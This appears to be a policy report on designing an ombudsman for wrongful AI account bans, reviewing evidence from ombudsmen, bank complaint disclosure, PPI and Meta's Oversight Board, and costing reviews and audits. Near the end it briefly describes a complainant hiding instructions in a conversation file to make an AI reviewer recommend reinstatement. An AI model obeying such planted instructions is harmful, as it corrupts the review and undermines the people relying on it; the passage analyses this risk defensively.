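Only about one banned Claude user in 29 appeals to Anthropic, and fewer still would go on to an ombudsman. The rest would benefit only if the ombudsman's work led the company to ban fewer innocent people. The Centre for Competition Policy (2025), a British research centre, calls the ombudsman's office "a key actor in improving business and public authority behaviour". But the legal scholar Richard Kirkham, in a conference paper on ombudsmen, doubts that anyone has fully demonstrated that they promote accountability, trust and justice as they are supposed to.

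A ruling about one person could change how a company treats everyone else in at least six ways.

| Route | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Case fees | Disputes cost the company enough that it tries to prevent them |
| Published complaints or league tables | Customers see which companies do badly and go elsewhere |
| Precedent | The company applies the reasoning in one ruling to similar cases |
| Systemic investigation | The ombudsman finds a common cause and the company removes it |
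| Referral to a regulator | A body that can punish the company takes up the problem |
| Embarrassment | Executives change a practice to avoid a critical report or bad press |

Economists have used large datasets to study published complaints, but research on ombudsmen's rulings relies mostly on interviews with the officials who received them. These interviews can help explain how people react to a ruling, but they can't measure how much an institution has changed.

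### Courts and the ombudsman in the Netherlands

Hertogh (2001), in *Coercion, Cooperation and Control*, compared how administrative courts and the National Ombudsman influenced Dutch government agencies. Only the courts can annul a decision, but Hertogh found that their rulings were more likely to put officials on the defensive. The ombudsman's cooperative approach made it easier for officials to change their policies and procedures, according to the summary in Gill (2016), *Administrative justice and the control of bureaucratic decision-making*.

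Much of that cooperation took place by telephone and in meetings. *The surplus value of the ombudsman* (ten Berge and Langbroek, 2005) reports that the Dutch office closed 76 per cent of its inquiries in 2004 without a report, mostly because its staff had stepped in and settled the matter. It issued 506 reports that year. Informal settlement is quick, but it leaves nothing for officials elsewhere to read, so an ombudsman who settles nearly everything can offer few precedents.

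The comparison with the courts is also imperfect, because the courts and the ombudsman handled different kinds of complaints. The Dutch ombudsman could not investigate decisions that could be challenged in the administrative courts, so it dealt largely with delays, unanswered letters and poor treatment. Officials may find it easier to answer letters faster than to give up a policy. An account ban is closer to the decisions that went to court, so an AI company might be more defensive about it than Hertogh's findings suggest.

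Ombudsmen may also influence institutions through coercion, not just cooperation. Gill cites a study by Pajuoja, which found that Finland's ombudsman had a great deal of influence and attributed this to strong coercive powers, including the power to prosecute officials.

### Six English councils

Gill's own research is the closest look at what officials do after they lose. He interviewed 44 staff at six English councils who worked on school admissions, school transport and special educational needs. He also interviewed ombudsman staff, judges and organisations that help parents. He asked how the councils responded to the Local Government Ombudsman, a specialist tribunal and the courts.

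None of the council staff described refusing to follow an ombudsman's decision. They compensated or otherwise helped the person who complained, told colleagues about the case, and often made a small change to a procedure or guidance note. Some councils trained staff or reviewed similar cases. One manager thought these small responses added up to significant changes over time. But almost all the examples came from a council's own cases, and rulings against other councils seemed to make no difference.

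The councils' admissions work resembled automated moderation in some ways. One council handled about 40,000 applications a year, and another used a computer system to match children to the admission criteria. Staff valued consistency and distrusted exceptions. The ombudsman saw only a few of these cases, and its concern for the individual child conflicted with the staff's idea of a fair system. Engineers who judge a classifier by its overall error rate may react similarly to an ombudsman who raises one novelist's case.

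A dispute over school transport costs shows how a council can obey a ruling without changing its policy. A tribunal had decided that councils should sometimes pay the extra cost of taking a child to the school the parents preferred. One council's lawyer advised changing its policy to match, but the council kept it. A manager who spoke to Gill said the council might reconsider if he had his "ears boxed" at the tribunal more than once. Parents could still win on appeal, but the old policy applied to everyone else. An AI company could likewise restore the accounts of users who complained without changing its classifier.

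The ombudsman's investigators thought embarrassment had more effect. They said that councils went to great lengths to avoid a critical public report, and that one had reviewed its whole special-needs service for that reason after a run of complaints. Some council staff rang to ask for harsh criticism because a department needed "to get its act in order". An ombudsman can evidently help people inside an institution who already want to change it. At an AI company, these might be appeals staff who have been telling engineers about the same false flag for months.

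The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman still publishes its findings council by council. Its *Decisions for Sheffield City Council* includes a case from November 2025 in which the council had failed to explain the financial side of a fostering arrangement. The council agreed to apologise, pay the complainant and improve its service. It is harder to establish whether such promises lead to better service. An ombudsman manager told Gill that councils accepted about 95 per cent of recommendations, but admitted that the office made few checks.

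Gill concludes that the three bodies usually got a remedy for the individual, but that their control over the councils' wider decisions was "likely to have been limited". He set out to explain how control works rather than to measure it. The officials he studied had reason to overstate their own willingness to learn, which makes the modest results more convincing. His earlier, smaller study of Scottish housing departments also found that officials knew little about the ombudsman's rulings.

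Other studies are more favourable. A study of Toronto's municipal ombudsman found an "overwhelming positive impact", but the ombudsman had commissioned it. Van Acker and Bouckaert (2019), in *The impact of supreme audit institutions and ombudsmen*, looked at 14 cases in Belgium and the Netherlands and found that politics explained the results better than the investigators' methods did. Governments carried out recommendations that suited a coalition agreement or helped a politician save face. Only four of the cases involved ombudsmen, all Belgian, so this result is only suggestive. The equivalent at an AI company would be whether a recommendation suited what its leaders already wanted.

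### What happened when complaints became public

The best numerical evidence comes from American banking. On 28 March 2013, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published 44,857 mortgage complaints online, naming the banks. *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection* (Dou and Roh, 2024) tests whether customers and banks reacted.

A bad bank may lose customers even without the release, so simply comparing banks with many and few complaints would prove little. Dou and Roh instead used the fact that the same bank had many complaints in some counties and few in others. They compared how applications changed after the release, both between banks in the same county and between counties for the same bank. A bank's national troubles should affect all its counties, and a local recession should affect all the banks in a county, so neither can easily explain a fall in applications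 to one bank in one county.

They found that a bank whose complaints in a county were one standard deviation higher received 10.5 per cent fewer mortgage applications there. The effect first appeared in 2014, and was larger in counties with more competition among lenders and more high-school graduates. For the more serious complaints, the effect was smaller among minority applicants than among white applicants. The total number of applications to the large banks didn't change detectably, so borrowers had apparently moved from one bank to another.

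Losing customers gives a bank a reason to improve, but the evidence that banks did improve is weaker. Complaint numbers tend to return towards normal after a bad month, and Dou and Roh measured how fast. Before the release, a bank with 100 more complaints than usual in one month would typically have had about 44 more than usual in the next month, compared with about 37 afterwards. The banks with the most complaints accounted for the change.

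This second test has no comparison group. New federal rules on how lenders service mortgages took effect in January 2014 and could have helped banks resolve problems sooner. Random swings in complaint numbers would also make bad periods look shorter, even if service stayed the same. Banks may also have feared the CFPB more than they feared their customers, since banks with more complaints at the time of the release faced more enforcement action over the following five years.

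The fall in applications had faded by 2016 and 2017. Dou and Roh point out that banks may have dealt with their customers' complaints by then. Customers may also have forgotten about the database, or looked at newer complaints than the ones listed in March 2013, which the study used to rank banks.

Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues (2024), in *Disciplining Banks through Disclosure*, studied mostly smaller banks, with assets of $1 billion to $25 billion. Those with published complaints lost deposits and mortgage market share. Some evidence suggests that banks responded by offering savers higher interest rates, a way to replace lost customers without treating anyone better. Unlike Dou and Roh, they found no significant reaction in share prices when the CFPB released the mortgage complaints. The difference may come from the choice of banks, as the banks in their sample drew only 3.4 per cent of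 complaints against banks.

Li (2024), in *Does the Disclosure of Consumer Complaints Reduce Racial Disparities*, comes closest to measuring how banks treat people who never complained. In 2015 the CFPB began to publish complaints in customers' own words. Li compared changes at banks with published complaints to changes at other banks, and found that racial gaps in interest rates and loan refusals narrowed at the first group. He estimates that publication saves minority borrowers $102 million in interest and helps more than 14,000 minority households get a loan each year. The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups otherwise changed in the same way, which is a substantial assumption because the CFPB publishes complaints only about the larger banks it supervises.

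A league table of AI companies might affect developers similarly, since they have money at stake and can choose between models. It would need to show wrongful bans as a share of users, or the most popular chatbot would look the worst because of its size. Companies would also put their effort into whatever the table counted. Dou and Roh warn that banks may have moved resources from products outside the database to mortgages, and an AI company ranked only on wrongful bans could improve its position by leaving dangerous accounts open.

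All three studies are about complaints that nobody had ruled on. Very few studies of comparable quality cover how an ombudsman's decisions affect a company's conduct.

### Precedent, and changing the customer instead

Some of the strongest claims that ombudsman rulings change firms' conduct come from critics of that influence. *Who Regulates the Regulators?*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, argues that the Financial Ombudsman Service in effect regulates British finance because its decisions direct how firms behave. The minister in charge of the 2026 reforms made a similar argument. If they are right, precedent is fairly effective at changing conduct. But an industry that wants looser rules has reason to exaggerate how much an ombudsman constrains it. A count of cases in which a firm changed a product after a ruling would be more persuasive.

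Sharon Gilad's *Accountability or Expectations Management?* (2008), based on observation inside the Financial Ombudsman Service, suggests that such bodies both hold firms to account and manage what professionals regard as customers' "excessive expectations for redress". On this view, a complaint may change what the customer expects without changing how the firm behaves.

Someone who lost money on an investment may have a right to a clear explanation but not to compensation. An ombudsman can help by giving that explanation, which the person may believe more readily from an outsider than from the firm. But the ombudsman's staff may come to share the industry's idea of what is reasonable and talk people out of good complaints. Gilad offered this argument as a hypothesis for others to test, and didn't estimate how often ombudsmen help or harm people in these ways. *An intra-organisational perspective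 on the role of consumer complaint handling*, an Oxford thesis on the same ombudsman service, adds that outside pressure affects a complaint handler only through its own ethos and internal controls.

An AI ombudsman would face the same danger. Its investigators would work with safety teams every day and hear their compelling accounts of real attacks, but they would deal with each user only once. After a year, they might accept "the classifier has to be cautious" as an answer to almost any complaint.

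### Payment protection insurance

The payment protection insurance (PPI) scandal is the largest test of whether individual rulings can change an industry. British banks sold PPI with loans, mortgages and credit cards to cover repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost a job. Many buyers could never have made a claim, for instance because they were self-employed, and some didn't know they had the insurance. New PPI complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service rose from about 11,000 in 2007/08 to 49,000 in 2009/10 and 400,000 in 2013/14.

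The banks had plenty of opportunity to learn from the ombudsman's decisions, because they lost thousands of very similar cases. Beyond a small free allowance, they also paid a fee of about £500 for each case, on top of the compensation. Yet they kept rejecting complaints that the ombudsman then upheld. In 2011/12 it found for the customer in more than four-fifths of the payment protection insurance (PPI) cases it resolved.

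The size of the debts relative to the case fee explains much of this. Suppose a bank owes £2,500 to each of 100 customers. Paying them all would cost £250,000. If the bank rejects every complaint and 20 customers go to the ombudsman and win, it pays £60,000, including a £500 fee for each case. Rejecting everyone stays cheaper until 84 customers go to the ombudsman and win. If the bank owed each customer only £20, the same fee would make rejection more expensive once four did. Case fees could therefore influence an AI company's refunds more than they influenced PPI refunds.

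Besides deciding cases, the ombudsman asked the Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, in July 2008 to deal with payment protection insurance (PPI) across the industry. In August 2010 the regulator published new standards for handling PPI complaints, which also required firms to look for the causes of complaints and consider whether they owed anything to customers who had not complained. The banks' trade association challenged the standards, and the ombudsman's use of them, in the High Court and lost in April 2011. The banks did not appeal, and set aside billions of pounds for compensation. Firms eventually repaid more than £38 billion.

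Even then, some of the old conduct continued. In 2015 the new regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, fined Lloyds £117 million for mishandling PPI complaints in 2012 and 2013. Lloyds had told its complaint handlers to assume that its sales processes were sound unless they heard otherwise, so they rejected many valid complaints. The equivalent at an AI company would be an appeals team that assumes the classifier is right.

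The ombudsman's cases revealed the scale of the problem, and the court's ruling protected the ombudsman's way of judging them. But the regulator had been fining firms over PPI sales since 2006, journalists had campaigned about it, and claims companies were advertising for customers, so the ombudsman can't take all the credit. Large-scale compensation came only after the regulator, which had power over the whole industry, had set a standard and a court had confirmed it, almost three years after the ombudsman asked for help. In a country with no such regulator, an ombudsman for AI companies would have no body with industry-wide power to ask for help.

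### Referrals in Australian telecoms

Australia has a smaller, more recent example of an ombudsman backed by a regulator. Between October and December 2025, the telecoms regulator, ACMA, checked one provider's complaint handling after the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman referred a systemic issue, according to ACMA's *Action on telco consumer protections*. The next quarter, ACMA opened a full investigation into a provider after a referral of the same kind. It did not name the provider in either case, so both actions may have come from the same referral. They show that the ombudsman can prompt the regulator to investigate, but an investigation does not necessarily change a provider's conduct.

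The ombudsman ordered a company called Best Telecom to refund a customer, but the company didn't pay. In February 2026 ACMA directed it to pay the refund, set up a training programme for its complaints staff, and introduce systems to make sure it followed the ombudsman's decisions in future. If Best Telecom complies, other customers will benefit too. The ombudsman could not have ordered the training by itself, but ACMA might never have heard about the refund without the ombudsman.

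### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt by a technology company to set up its own outside reviewer. Meta, then called Facebook, committed $130 million in 2019 to a trust that pays for the Board, and added $150 million in 2022. The trust keeps executives from cutting the Board's budget after an unwelcome ruling, although Meta is its only funder. Meta must follow the Board's decision on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. It must respond publicly to the Board's general recommendations but can decline them.

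Users sent Meta's Oversight Board nearly 1.3 million appeals in 2022, and it published 12 full decisions. The Board chooses cases that raise wider problems rather than trying to hear everyone, so its value depends mainly on what Meta does with its recommendations. By the end of 2025 it had made more than 300, and by the Board's count Meta had carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of them.

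That rate is much better than Meta's rate with Europe's dispute settlement bodies, but the two aren't comparable. "Progress" can include a promise Meta hasn't yet fulfilled, and a clearer definition in a policy counts as much as a change to the software that removes millions of posts. Meta may also have already planned some of the changes. The Board has had less say on bigger questions. When Meta abruptly relaxed its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the Board could only criticise the haste afterwards.

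One early case changed how Facebook punishes accounts. In 2021 Facebook asked the Oversight Board to review its suspension of Donald Trump. The Board agreed with the suspension, but objected that it had no end date and didn't match any published penalty. A month later Facebook set the suspension at two years and published a scale of penalties for public figures during unrest. But Facebook had referred the case itself, and the case was getting worldwide attention.

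The Board could not review ordinary account bans until Meta invited it to review one as a pilot in 2026. McConnell's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* describes the case from a Board member's perspective. The banned Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers and had repeatedly threatened and sexually degraded a female journalist. Meta removed posts and gave the user strikes, then permanently closed the account after the journalist contacted Meta's staff. The Board upheld the ban.

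The Board was much less satisfied with the system behind the ban. Meta closes some accounts after a single "egregious" violation and others after a build-up of "regular" or "severe" strikes, and the Board found the line between severe and egregious unclear and often contradictory. Instagram had no temporary suspensions for breaking its rules, and its only account-level penalty short of a permanent ban was a temporary block on live broadcasting. The Board asked Meta to explain all its account penalties in one place. It also called on platforms in general to tell users promptly which rule they had broken and whether AI had played a part, and to let them write an explanation when they appeal.

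Others had pressed for similar changes. Members of the Integrity Institute, a network of people who work on online safety, told the Board that most banned users get little or no explanation (Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues, *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*). They recommended limited penalties before permanent ones, arguing that many users behave better after a platform removes a post. If Meta now adopts temporary suspensions, the Board will be one of several bodies that asked for them.

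The case also bears on whether Meta treats similar cases the same way. The journalist reached someone at Meta, and the permanent ban followed. A target of similar abuse who didn't know whom to contact might have had to wait longer. One case isn't enough to show how common this is.

The Board still has no standing mandate to hear account cases. McConnell describes a "constant drumbeat" of users who can see no reason for their bans, none of whom can yet bring a case to the Board. An AI company that set up a board on these terms could invite it to look only at bans that were easy to defend. The company might get good advice about its penalties, as Meta did, but the board would learn little about how many innocent people the company had banned.

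### Other reasons conduct might change

Companies often improve for reasons that have nothing to do with an ombudsman. Public criticism alone persuaded Anthropic, within a day, to start telling users when it moved them to a weaker model. Published complaints had stronger effects in counties with more lenders, which suggests that competition matters too. In Australia, ACMA announced in early 2026 that it would replace the telecoms industry's own consumer code with an enforceable standard. If service improves there in the next few years, it will be hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the ombudsman, the regulator or the companies themselves.

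These influences also work through each other. A newspaper may write about bans because an ombudsman has published figures, and a regulator may then act because of the newspaper's coverage. If none of them would have been enough alone, it is more useful to ask whether the company would have changed as much, or as soon, without the ombudsman than to ask which of them caused the change.

A fall in complaints is weak evidence that an ombudsman has changed how institutions behave. Australian phone and internet providers received 182,292 complaints in the last quarter of 2025, 14.4 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Service may have improved, but customers may also have given up on complaining or not known how to. The share of complaints that went on to the ombudsman rose to 7.3 per cent. Providers may have fixed the easy problems and left the hard ones, or they may have become worse at dealing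 with the people who still complained.

The ombudsman's workload doesn't show whether institutions changed how they behave. ACMA gave the previous quarter's escalation rate as 6.5 per cent in one report and 6.9 per cent in the next. The number of complaints reaching the ombudsman rose by about 1 per cent between the two quarters if the lower figure is right, but fell by about 5 per cent if the higher one is.

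Companies also decide what to record as a complaint. In early 2026 ACMA, Australia's telecoms regulator, held 26 meetings with providers to check how they applied its definitions. It also formally warned Skymesh, a small internet provider, for breaking the record-keeping rules 20 times. An AI company has even more control over its figures. It could reduce the number of appeals by moving the appeal form to a less obvious page, or by banning people who are unlikely to appeal.

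A better test would begin before the ombudsman's office opened. Each year, independent reviewers could estimate a company's error rate from a random sample of its decisions, using the same standards and without knowing which year a case came from. If some companies joined the scheme earlier than others, researchers could compare the changes in their error rates, much as Dou and Roh compared banks. With only three or four large companies, the result would still be uncertain, since a new model or a change of leadership at one of them could account for the difference.

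## What could work with millions of bans a year

### The cost of reading every case

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 398,000 appeals in the first half of the year, or about 796,000 a year at the same rate. If banned users went to an outside body as often as Australian phone and internet customers do, 6.9 per cent of those appeals, or about 55,000, would go to an ombudsman. Handling them would cost about £64 million a year at the Financial Ombudsman Service's average of £1,174 a case, and would take roughly 770 staff at its output of 72 cases per worker.

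The estimate depends heavily on how many users appeal and how many of those persist.

| Assumption | Cases a year | Cost | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One appeal in 1,000 goes to the outside body | 800 | £0.9 million | 11 |
| 6.9% go on, but appeals fall back to their late-2025 level | 7,200 | £8.4 million | 100 |
| 6.9% go on, with appeals at their early-2026 level | 55,000 | £64 million | 770 |
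| Every refused appeal goes on | 712,000 | £836 million | 9,900 |

Banned users could be more persistent than phone customers. A phone company can often settle a complaint with a discount, while Anthropic refuses about nine appeals in ten. Banned users can also have another company's chatbot write their next complaint in seconds. But many have lost only a free account and can sign up with a competitor the same day.

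Reviewing an account ban may cost less than the British figure per case. A financial investigator may have to reconstruct years of loan payments, while a chatbot ban may involve only one short conversation and one rule. If a case took one working day instead of three, the 55,000 cases would cost about £21 million. But some disputes would need vetted specialists to examine secret detection methods, and users would write in dozens of languages, both of which would add to the cost.

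Nobody can calculate the cost of an industry-wide body, because OpenAI and Google don't publish comparable worldwide figures. If the other companies together produced twice as many cases as Anthropic, the body would receive about 165,000 a year. The Financial Ombudsman Service took on 214,872 new cases in 2025/26, so a large, well-funded office could manage that caseload. A shared body would also spread its fixed costs over more cases. If premises, software and specialist staff cost £10 million a year and each case cost another £500, a body for Anthropic alone would spend about £680 per case, and the shared body about £560. The saving would shrink if every company's classifiers needed separate testing.

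A bigger problem is that the money would help few people. If the ombudsman decided 30 per cent of the 55,000 cases for the user, as the British service does, it would restore about 16,500 accounts at £3,900 each. Anthropic is banning accounts at a rate of 22.8 million a year. If unappealed bans are wrong as often as appealed ones, more than 2 million of these are mistakes, and individual review would correct less than 1 per cent of them.

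### Five ways to use an ombudsman's time

An ombudsman doesn't have to investigate every complaint. The table compares five designs on the four tests of fairness.

| Design | Fewer wrong decisions | Fair hearing | Like cases treated alike | People who never complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every escalated case | Corrects those cases only | Yes, for everyone who persists | Weak if many investigators work separately | No help |
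| Review only cases of serious harm | Corrects a few costly errors | Yes, for a small group | Depends on a consistent definition of harm | No help |
| Decide lead cases and apply them to similar bans | Corrects errors with a shared cause | Full for the lead complainants, limited for others | Strong | Helps if the company must apply the ruling to everyone |
| Audit a random sample of bans | Measures errors and reveals causes | None | Can expose inconsistent decisions | Finds their cases, but repairs only those in the sample |
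| Investigate a practice and order the company to re-review | Can remove a cause of many errors | Little | Strong | Helps most |

Restricting individual review to cases of serious harm would save a lot of money. If one escalated case in ten involved a lost livelihood or irreplaceable data, the ombudsman would have about 5,500 cases. Reviewing them would cost about £13 million, even at twice the British cost per case. Deciding which harms count as serious would be difficult. A company can document lost revenue more easily than a disabled user can show how much they relied on a chatbot to write letters. The seriousness of the accusation should count too, because a false report of child abuse can do lasting damage to someone who has lost no money.

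Lead cases work well when many bans depend on the same disputed point. Suppose 5,000 people complain that a company closed their accounts because they had each shared a device with a banned user. The ombudsman could pick ten complaints that involve different kinds of sharing, such as through a second-hand laptop, a family computer or a university library. If it ruled that a shared device is not enough evidence for a ban, the company would have to reopen every account it had closed on that evidence alone. Some of those accounts would belong to fraudsters, because the ruling would establish only that the evidence was too weak. Lead cases are much less useful when the result depends on what each person wrote, because a ruling that one novelist's murder scene was harmless would do little to settle whether another violent conversation was.

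### Auditing a random sample

To learn how often a company bans people wrongly, an auditor needs surprisingly few files. The number is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *e*²

where *p* is the expected error rate, *e* is the margin of error and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 per cent confidence. For an error rate near 5 per cent and a margin of one percentage point, that gives 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,825 files. The total number of bans hardly matters. A company with 100,000 bans would need a sample of about 1,790, and one with 22.8 million would need 1,825, provided every ban had the same chance of selection.

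Reading 1,825 files at the British unit cost would come to £2.1 million, about a thirtieth of the cost of individual review. If the auditor found 91 mistakes in those files, the error rate would be between about 4 and 6 per cent, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 million wrongful bans a year at Anthropic's current rate of bans.

A single sample may include too few ordinary users, the group that matters most, to estimate their error rate precisely. Suppose again that 10 million of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans hit fake accounts. Only about 224 of the 1,825 files would then concern ordinary users, and the margin of error for them would be nearly three percentage points. The auditor should therefore draw separate samples for bans over region, fraud and misuse. Very low error rates also require larger samples. If the true rate were 0.37 per cent, a margin of one point would be useless, and estimating the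 rate to within a tenth of a point would take about 14,000 files. The auditor also needs a sample of flagged accounts that the company left open.

An auditor who reads only the file doesn't hear from the user, so some wrongful bans will look correct. The auditor could ask everyone in the sample for their side, although not everyone would reply.

The company's own appeal records are a cheaper but much weaker check. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, treats successful appeals as a minimum count of wrong decisions. In its example, a platform promises that no more than 3 per cent of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. The limit was 30,000, so the platform has missed its target even if all its other removals were correct, unless more than 36 per cent of the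 reversals were made for reasons other than error.

Nobody can apply this test to Anthropic yet, because the company hasn't published a target for wrongful bans. The test also requires following one set of bans through to the end, but Anthropic reports appeals by half-year, so some of the 42,000 reversals may concern bans from the previous period. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to set an accuracy target in advance. An ombudsman could ask a company to set one, but the company could meet it by refusing more appeals, so meeting the target would not be evidence of accuracy without an independently checked sample of bans.

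### From one faulty rule to many accounts

An audit is much more useful if the auditor records why each mistake happened. Suppose 64 of the 1,825 files involved bans that depended on a single signal, such as a shared office network, and 40 of those bans were wrong. Across 22.8 million bans a year, that signal would account for about 800,000 bans, of which about 500,000 would be mistakes. The margin of error is wide, with the number of mistakes ranging from roughly 350,000 to 650,000, but even the lowest figure is many times what individual review could correct.

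The ombudsman could then order the company to rerun all 800,000 decisions without the signal. Accounts with enough other evidence against them would stay closed. The company would reopen the rest, but a person would first read any that involved an allegation of violence or abuse. The audit would cost about £4 for each wrongly closed account it helped to restore, not counting the company's own work.

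This example favours auditing because nearly half the errors share a cause. If the 91 mistakes had 91 different causes, the audit would still give a good estimate of the error rate, but no single fix would prevent many mistakes. Even finding a shared cause only helps if someone can make the company act on it. The English council, for example, kept its transport policy after losing a case.

Reviewing a sample doesn't guarantee better decisions either. At the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on veterans' benefits, staff randomly selected 5 to 10 per cent of draft decisions for quality review. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Ames and others which found that these reviews had no appreciable effect on how many cases came back from appeal for a new decision. The reviewers may have looked for different faults from the appeal judges. An AI company's auditors could make the same mistake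 if they only checked whether staff had followed the company's procedure.

A combination of designs would do better than any one of them. Reviewing 5,500 serious cases and auditing 1,825 files from each of four groups of bans would cost about £21 million a year, a third of the cost of reviewing all 55,000 escalated cases. Systemic investigations would cost extra. Most people with a minor dispute would get no individual ruling from the ombudsman, which is a real loss, but they would have a better chance of getting their accounts back if their bans came from an error that affected many users.

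### What happens when ombudsmen use AI

Ombudsmen already use AI for some of this work, but mostly not to decide cases. The Financial Ombudsman Service gives all its staff an AI assistant for everyday tasks and leaves decisions to people. According to the Legal Ombudsman's *An update on LeO's digital transformation strategy* (2026), automated sorting helped the office clear backlogs of new complaints quickly. The office has also used AI to help draft decisions on complaints about its own service, and planned to test the same approach on complaints about lawyers.

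Evidence of accuracy is scarce. The Legal Ombudsman's update gives no error rates. A researcher who examined 45 AI tools in the justice system found public evaluation data for only seven, according to Legal Futures' *Impact of AI on people seeking justice “not being measured”*.

One of the better-documented trials comes from Britain's asylum system, where caseworkers read interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers who received AI summaries with others who didn't. Those with summaries spent 23 minutes less on each transcript, or about a third less time, and a check found that their decisions were of similar quality. But specialists removed the 9 per cent of summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete before any caseworker saw them, so the trial didn't test what happens when someone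 relies on a bad summary. The comparison group also had only 15 caseworkers.

Savings of that size would hardly change the cost of an AI ombudsman. Saving 23 minutes on each of 55,000 cases would free about 21,000 hours, the work of 13 people out of 770. Reading is only part of an investigation, and most chatbot files would be shorter than an asylum interview. AI would have to take over much of the judgement as well to make individual review cheap, and that carries greater risks.

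### When the reviewer repeats the classifier's mistakes

A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone who makes different mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested whether AI judges make different mistakes from each other by asking leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

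Suppose a classifier bans 1,000 accounts, 80 of them wrongly, and a second model with the same 8 per cent error rate checks the bans. The table shows the results if the two models' errors were independent and if they were as correlated as Hossain and colleagues measured.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful bans the second model catches | 74 | 32 |
| Wrongful bans it confirms | 6 | 48 |
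| Correct bans it disputes | 74 | 32 |
| Share of the bans it confirms that are wrong | 0.8% | 5.1% |

At the measured correlation, the second model would confirm most of the mistaken bans, so its agreement would be weak evidence that a ban was right. But half of the 64 bans it disputed would be wrong, so an ombudsman could send those to a person first. The ombudsman should also have people read a random sample of the rest. The calculation is only a rough guide, because choosing between two answers is a different task from judging a ban.

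Using another company's model may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference on their main test, with correlations of 0.40 within Google's models and 0.42 across companies. Smaller open models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones, though they were also less accurate. Changing the type of software may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all its confident errors. Some of these may not have been errors, because the human raters disagreed with each other.

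Having a human make the final decision is only a partial safeguard. In an experiment on reporting illegal content, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) gave people AI advice that was sometimes too broad. With a conventional explanation, 81.5 per cent still chose severe enforcement. With a design meant to make them weigh the evidence themselves, 91.7 per cent did, though the difference could be due to chance. Investigators should therefore read the conversation and form a view before they see the AI's recommendation, at least in serious cases.

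AI is better suited to audits, because an auditor can correct an average for known errors. At Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, have a language model label a random sample every day to estimate how many views go to content that breaks the rules. This costs less than a tenth as much as human review. They check the model against human labels and can adjust the result with a standard formula:

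true rate = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

For an audit of bans, *r* would be the share of wrongful bans the AI catches and *f* the share of correct bans it wrongly disputes. In the example with correlated errors, the AI disputes 6.4 per cent of all bans, *r* is 40 per cent and *f* is 3.5 per cent. From these figures, the formula gives the true error rate of about 8 per cent, even though the AI missed most of the mistakes. The formula can't identify the wrongly banned users the AI missed. It also works only if people have measured *r* and *f* correctly on files drawn from the same population. If the human checkers misapply a rule in the same way as the classifier, the corrected figure will be wrong.

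### Bulk appeals and probing

Fraudsters would also use a free appeal. Someone who has lost 10,000 fake accounts could have a chatbot write 10,000 different complaints at almost no cost. Reviewing each separately would cost the ombudsman £11.7 million, and if reviewers mistakenly upheld one in a hundred, the fraudster would get 100 accounts back.

Europe's dispute bodies haven't had this problem so far. The ODS Network reported in May 2026 that its members' data showed no worrying pattern of abuse, and it argues that many complaints from one person aren't abuse in themselves. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the bodies earn fees from disputes and so have little reason to look for abuse. They also seldom get accounts restored, which makes them a less attractive target for abuse than an ombudsman that could order reinstatement.

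Skeadas and colleagues suggest matching the process for banning an account to the effort behind it, since a script can create hundreds of accounts a second while human review takes time and money. They would require human review before a permanent ban on an established account run by a person, and let platforms sanction scripted accounts in bulk. An ombudsman could follow the same principle by treating 10,000 linked accounts as one case. But a student who opened a first account during a purge would look much like a bot, and a mistaken link would group that student's complaint with a fraudster's. New users need a simple way to have their complaints separated, such as proving to the ombudsman that they are a real person with one complaint. The ombudsman should run that check itself and not pass on documents, because some complaints are about what happened when users showed a company their passport.

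Other attackers may appeal mainly to learn how detection works. Suppose a company bans every account on a device once the device has opened a certain number, between 1 and 100. A fraudster who can tell whether each attempt triggered a ban can halve the range every time and find the limit in seven tests. The fraudster learns this from the bans alone, so an appeal adds little unless the ombudsman explains what triggered the ban. Random audits are harder to exploit because outsiders can't choose which files the auditor draws.

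A complainant could also manipulate an AI reviewer by hiding instructions to recommend reinstatement in an old conversation that is part of the file. This is another reason not to let software reopen accounts by itself when the allegation is serious.

### When something else works better

Better internal appeals are the strongest alternative for ordinary mistakes. The company already has the file, can reopen an account in minutes, and doesn't have to explain its systems to an outsider. In a British trial of a standard complaints procedure, eight law firms and two barristers' chambers handled 631 complaints, and only 3 per cent went on to the Legal Ombudsman. Legal Futures' *Lawyers resolve most complaints themselves under LeO pilot* reports that the firms settled 57 per cent at an early stage, in seven days on average. Firms in a pilot may be more conscientious than most, and some clients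 may have given up. But if AI companies also settled 57 per cent early, an outside body would receive about 24,000 of Anthropic's appeals a year instead of 55,000, saving about £36 million.

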